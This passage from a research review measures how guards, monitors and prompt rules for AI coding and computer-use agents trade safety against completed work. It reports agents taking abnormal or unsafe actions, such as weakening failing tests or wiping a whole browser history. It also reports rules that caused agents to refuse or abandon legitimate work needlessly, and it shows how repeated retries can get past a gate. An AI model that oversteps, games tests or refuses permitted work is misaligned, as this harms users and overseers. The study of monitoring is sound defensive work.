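Some runs become both safer and less productive. Dai and Wang (2026), in *AgentGuard*, studied this with a system for coding agents that differs from Koohestani's framework of the same name. It collects past failures, turns them into 15 conditional rules and adds the relevant ones to the agent's prompt. One rule prohibits weakening a failing test unless the task calls for changing the test. The system doesn't block anything, so the agent can still ignore the rules.

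The researchers gave Claude Code 100 tasks, each containing one step designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as an unsafe request or a reference to a missing file. The agent attempted each task three times with the rules and three times without them.

| Outcome | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| At least one abnormal action | 69.0% | 26.7% |
| All feasible legitimate work completed | 49.0% | 42.0% |
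| Some legitimate work needlessly refused or abandoned | 0% | 19.3% |
| Legitimate work completed, bad step handled correctly, nothing abnormal | 21.7% | 35.0% |

Utility fell by 7 points when measured as finishing the legitimate work by any means, but rose by 13.3 points when the work also had to stay within the rules. It rose because more than half of the runs that finished the work without the rules in place had also misbehaved at some point.

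Dai and Wang describe the 7-point fall as statistically insignificant. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of 17 points to a gain of 3, so the data are also compatible with a substantial loss. Reviewers who compared individual runs found that the rules had prevented an abnormal action in 129 of 300 runs, but in 29 of those the agent also left some legitimate work undone. In another 26 runs, the agent left legitimate work undone without any safety benefit, and in one of these the rules also led to a new abnormal action.

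The reviewers could tell which runs had used the rules because the rules appeared in the traces. This might have influenced their judgments, although they agreed closely with one another. Every task also contained a trap, so the experiment doesn't show how often the rules would disrupt ordinary coding.

### A guard that changed few outcomes

A guard may also barely reduce utility because it rarely changes the outcome. In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) built 45 computer tasks, each with an ordinary request and a hidden way to cause damage. In one, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube entries from a browser's history. Clearing the whole history would fulfil the request but also delete entries from other sites that the user wanted to keep.

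The researchers chose tasks that their agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, could already complete in their original form. With hazards added, it completed 28 tasks safely (62.2 percent) and 17 unsafely (37.8 percent). The researchers then paired the agent with the guard that did best in a separate test of single actions, a prompted Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The guard could reject an action and explain why, and the agent had two chances to revise the action before the run ended.

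With the guard, the agent still completed 28 tasks safely. Unsafe completions fell to 15, or 33.3 percent, and 2 runs ended after the agent had used up its retries. The number of safe completions did not change because, compared with the unguarded runs of the same tasks, the guard turned one unsafe run into a safe one and halted one that had been safe. It also halted another unsafe run.

Three changed outcomes in 45 tasks could easily be due to chance. The 95 percent confidence interval for the guarded agent's unsafe rate is about 21 to 48 percent, so the test gives little reason to trust the agent even with the guard.

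The guard was poor at recognising the hazard. It classified 79.9 percent of actions correctly across the whole action test, but on actions taken from the modified tasks, all four guards tested were right only 43 to 57 percent of the time. A click on "clear history" looks like progress, and the guard has to infer from the screen that it would delete too much. For this task, a tool that deletes history for one named site would prevent the damage without a guard.

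### Why the completion rates can't be ranked

A table of these results sorted by utility would be misleading, because the researchers count different things.

| Study | What counts as completed | Rate without a guard |
|---|---|---|
| Mou and colleagues | The user's task on AgentDojo, with an injection present | 26.9% or 42.6%, depending on the agent |
| Zheng and colleagues | The benign task on AgentDojo | 89.7% |
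| Wang and colleagues | A safe household task | 64.8% |
| Dai and Wang | All legitimate work, with the trap handled and nothing abnormal | 21.7% |
| Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan | A task the agent could already do, with the added safety conditions met | 62.2% |

The same guard can produce different results on the same benchmark. Mou and colleagues found that TS-Guard's feedback raised GPT-4o's task completion rate on AgentDojo by 15.9 percentage points, and 1.2 percent of attacks succeeded with the guard in place. When Zheng and colleagues used TS-Guard with a newer agent, completion rose by 3.1 points and 6.2 percent of attacks succeeded. The newer agent already completed most tasks without a guard, which left little room for improvement.

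Comparisons between guards are more informative when researchers keep the agent, tasks and scoring the same. A developer choosing a guard would still need to test the options with their own agent and tasks.

### Time and computation

A gate delays every call it checks. StepGuard took 599.9 milliseconds per call, or 2.53 seconds for an average AgentDojo task, which was 7.24 percent of the total task time. The percentage is higher for faster agents. If the agent needed only 10 seconds for the same work, those 2.53 seconds would be about 20 percent of the total.

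A judge that interferes more often can also increase the number of checks. The agent made 5.86 checked calls per task with ShieldAgent-THU as the guard, compared with 4.22 with StepGuard, possibly because it had to retry more often. Each check also took longer, and checking took 5.25 seconds per task in total.

In the robot benchmark, AgentSpec's rules took negligible time. Llama Guard and EMBGuard took 0.12 to 0.60 seconds per task, while RoboSafe, which queries a language model about every action, took 22.81 seconds. The benchmark also compares the total time for tasks with and without a guard. One version of EMBGuard appears to make the robot 4 percent faster by that measure, but only because blocked tasks end early, so the time spent inside the guard is the better measure.

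Prompt rules like Dai and Wang's need no separate judge. Theirs increased the average cost of a run from $0.158 to $0.162 and its duration from 93.3 to 97.0 seconds.

OpenAI reportedly estimated in August 2026 that a monitor used at large scale needs roughly 20 percent as much computation as the process it monitors. Anthropic greatly reduced a similar overhead by redesigning its classifiers. The first generation, which screened conversations for dangerous requests, added 23.7 percent to the computation needed to run the model, while the later cascade, described earlier, added about 1 percent. Those classifiers detect a limited range of misuse in chatbot conversations, so the overhead of a monitor that investigates long agent runs may not fall as far.

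### Approval prompts and habit

Asking a person to approve an action, instead of blocking it automatically, avoids some false blocks but adds delay and effort. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is forged and the user needs 30 seconds to check each payment properly. The user would spend more than eight hours checking for every forgery found. Few people would stay attentive that long, and approving payments without reading them gives hardly any protection, even though it creates a record of consent.

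Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Code users accept 93 percent of permission prompts. Users may be approving out of habit, but the rate could also be high because most of the proposed actions were harmless. To measure habit, researchers would have to insert known bad actions among the prompts and count how many of those actions users approved.

Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code act without asking in roughly 20 percent of sessions, while highly experienced users did so in over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Some of them may have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong. Watching takes less effort, but users can't reliably interrupt in time to stop an irreversible payment.

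Prompting users less often, and only about unusual requests, could make each prompt more useful. Anthropic reported that restricting Claude Code to certain folders and network addresses cut permission prompts by 84 percent in internal use, because actions inside those limits no longer needed approval. Progent's rule, described earlier, has a similar effect because it prompts the user only when the agent requests a new permission. For the payments assistant, the harness could pay known suppliers within the daily cap and prompt the user only for a new payee or a changed account number.

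### Whether the trade-off is unavoidable

The argument that the trade-off is unavoidable starts from the error frontier described earlier. Once a gate reaches that frontier, catching more violations usually means blocking more permitted work, and never means blocking less.

This argument is valid, but it applies only when the gate already makes the best use of its information and receives no more, the agent proposes the same actions whatever the gate does, and the agent's tools stay the same. Developers can change each of these conditions.

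Existing judges often fall short of the best available trade-off between safety and completed work. Zheng and colleagues trained one version of StepGuard with a standard method and another with a method that gave more weight to whichever kind of action, safe or unsafe, the judge was currently getting wrong more often. With the second version, completed work rose from 85.3 to 90.7 percent on AgentDojo and from 60.0 to 66.7 percent on AgentDyn, while the attack success rate rose by only 0.3 points on each. This exchange is far more favourable than the changes produced by adding images in the robot benchmark.

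More information can improve both rule-following and task completion, as in the earlier example where the harness recorded what had prompted each email. Feedback also helps, because it gives the agent a chance to finish the task another way. Agent-C, which steers the model towards compliant calls as the model writes them, raised both rule-following and GPT-5's task completion.

Narrower tools can remove the need for a decision. Suppose the assistant's general `transfer` tool accepts any account number, so a judge has to decide whether each payment looks legitimate. The developer could replace it with a tool that accepts only an invoice number and pays the account on file for that supplier. An injected instruction to pay account 999 then has no effect, and routine payments need no judge. However, the assistant can't pay a new supplier until someone adds the account. That would hardly affect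 a landlord with ten regular suppliers, but it would prevent most of the work of an assistant that handles one-off refunds to strangers.

Once a developer has made the best possible use of a given agent, tools and information, there is still a trade-off between safety and usefulness. Published results rarely show that a design has reached that point. When an agent completes fewer tasks under a stricter setting, the loss applies to that setting, and a different design could still be both safer and more useful.

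### How blocking changes the next step

To estimate how much a gate reduces task performance, a developer might run it on old logs and count the calls it would have blocked. The estimate can be wrong because agents that behave identically in the logs may act differently after a block, as in Ray's earlier example of two systems.

Suppose the gate catches 90 percent of forged payments, and logs from runs in which nothing was blocked show one attempt per attacked run. The developer would predict that 10 percent of attacks succeed. That is correct if the assistant gives up after a block, but the logs can't show whether it would. If it makes up to five attempts and the gate's errors are independent, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent.

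Estimates based on logs can also exaggerate how much monitoring reduces task performance. Ray ran a 7-billion-parameter agent on AgentDojo 949 times under each of three conditions.

| Gate | Calls the gate stopped | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |

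The smaller judge stopped more than three-quarters of calls, yet the agent still completed 71 percent as many tasks as it had without a gate. That was a large loss for an agent that already failed three tasks out of four without the gate. The larger judge had little effect on completion, but its reduction in attacks wasn't statistically significant. In a separate comparison of 389 matched runs, 29 attacks succeeded only without that judge and 22 only with it.

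Ray also derives how a gate should take the agent's reaction into account. Let p be the probability that the proposed action is a violation, λ the cost of a violation and w the cost of blocking a permitted action. Let Γ be the expected future cost after a block minus the expected future cost after allowing the action. The gate should block when

λp − w(1 − p) ≥ Γ

Suppose λ = 100, w = 10 and p = 0.1, so the left side is 10 − 9 = 1. If the agent would continue the same way after either decision, Γ is 0 and the gate should block. If a block tends to trigger further risky attempts with an expected loss of 3, the gate should allow the action, although ending the run might be better. A threshold chosen from old logs does not account for Γ.

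Giving the gate memory can also reduce the cost of intervention. Ray calculated the lowest possible cost in a two-step mathematical model with a 5 percent limit on unsafe runs. It was 1.137 for a gate with a fixed threshold, 0.863 for one that also used the step number, and 0.551 for one that used all its past observations. The model is far simpler than a real agent, so the size of the saving may not carry over.

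Ray recommends that researchers report whether the agent can tell that a call was blocked, and that they run the same tasks with and without the gate. A developer needs to run these tasks in an isolated environment, since the agent may commit real violations when there is no gate.

### The further price for self-evolving agents

A check can also reject or delay changes that would have improved a self-evolving agent. The false-block rate doesn't capture this loss, because the agent may complete every task it is given and still perform worse than it could have.

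Delay usually accounts for the smaller part of the performance loss. Suppose the assistant finds one useful update a week, and each lets it complete another 2 percent of its tasks. A wait of 8.8 hours, the median for approvals in the AllPath trading experiment, is about 5 percent of a week, so it would lower the share of tasks completed by about 0.1 percentage points on average. For an agent that updates itself every few minutes, the same wait would stop nearly all progress.

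The effects of wrongly refusing an update last longer. If a safety test rejects 17 percent of good updates, as in the earlier calculation for a strict test, an agent with 20 good proposals keeps about 17 on average. If each update worked only when the one before it had been accepted, the agent would keep only about 4.8 on average. Refusing an apparently poor update can also prevent a good one later, as the ancestry of the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent showed.

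Researchers have measured very little of the task performance lost when monitors reject updates. Sah and colleagues counted the working changes that their recovery check rejected, but not how many future tasks those changes would have helped complete. Zhang and Li timed the approvals but didn't estimate how much the vetoes reduced performance. The hypergraph monitor's developers counted how many actions it checked, which measures the overhead of running the agent, not the effect of losing updates.

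The customer-service test in SEVerA comes closest to directly measuring how monitoring affects task performance. Formal contracts did not visibly reduce utility in that test, but it was small, and the contracts covered rules that a developer could write down exactly.

A fuller test would run two copies of the same agent on the same stream of tasks in an isolated environment. One copy would adopt every update that seemed useful, and the other only those that also passed the safety check. After several months, the difference in the number of tasks completed properly would reflect the effect of improvements that the check delayed or refused, and of anything the agent might have built on them.
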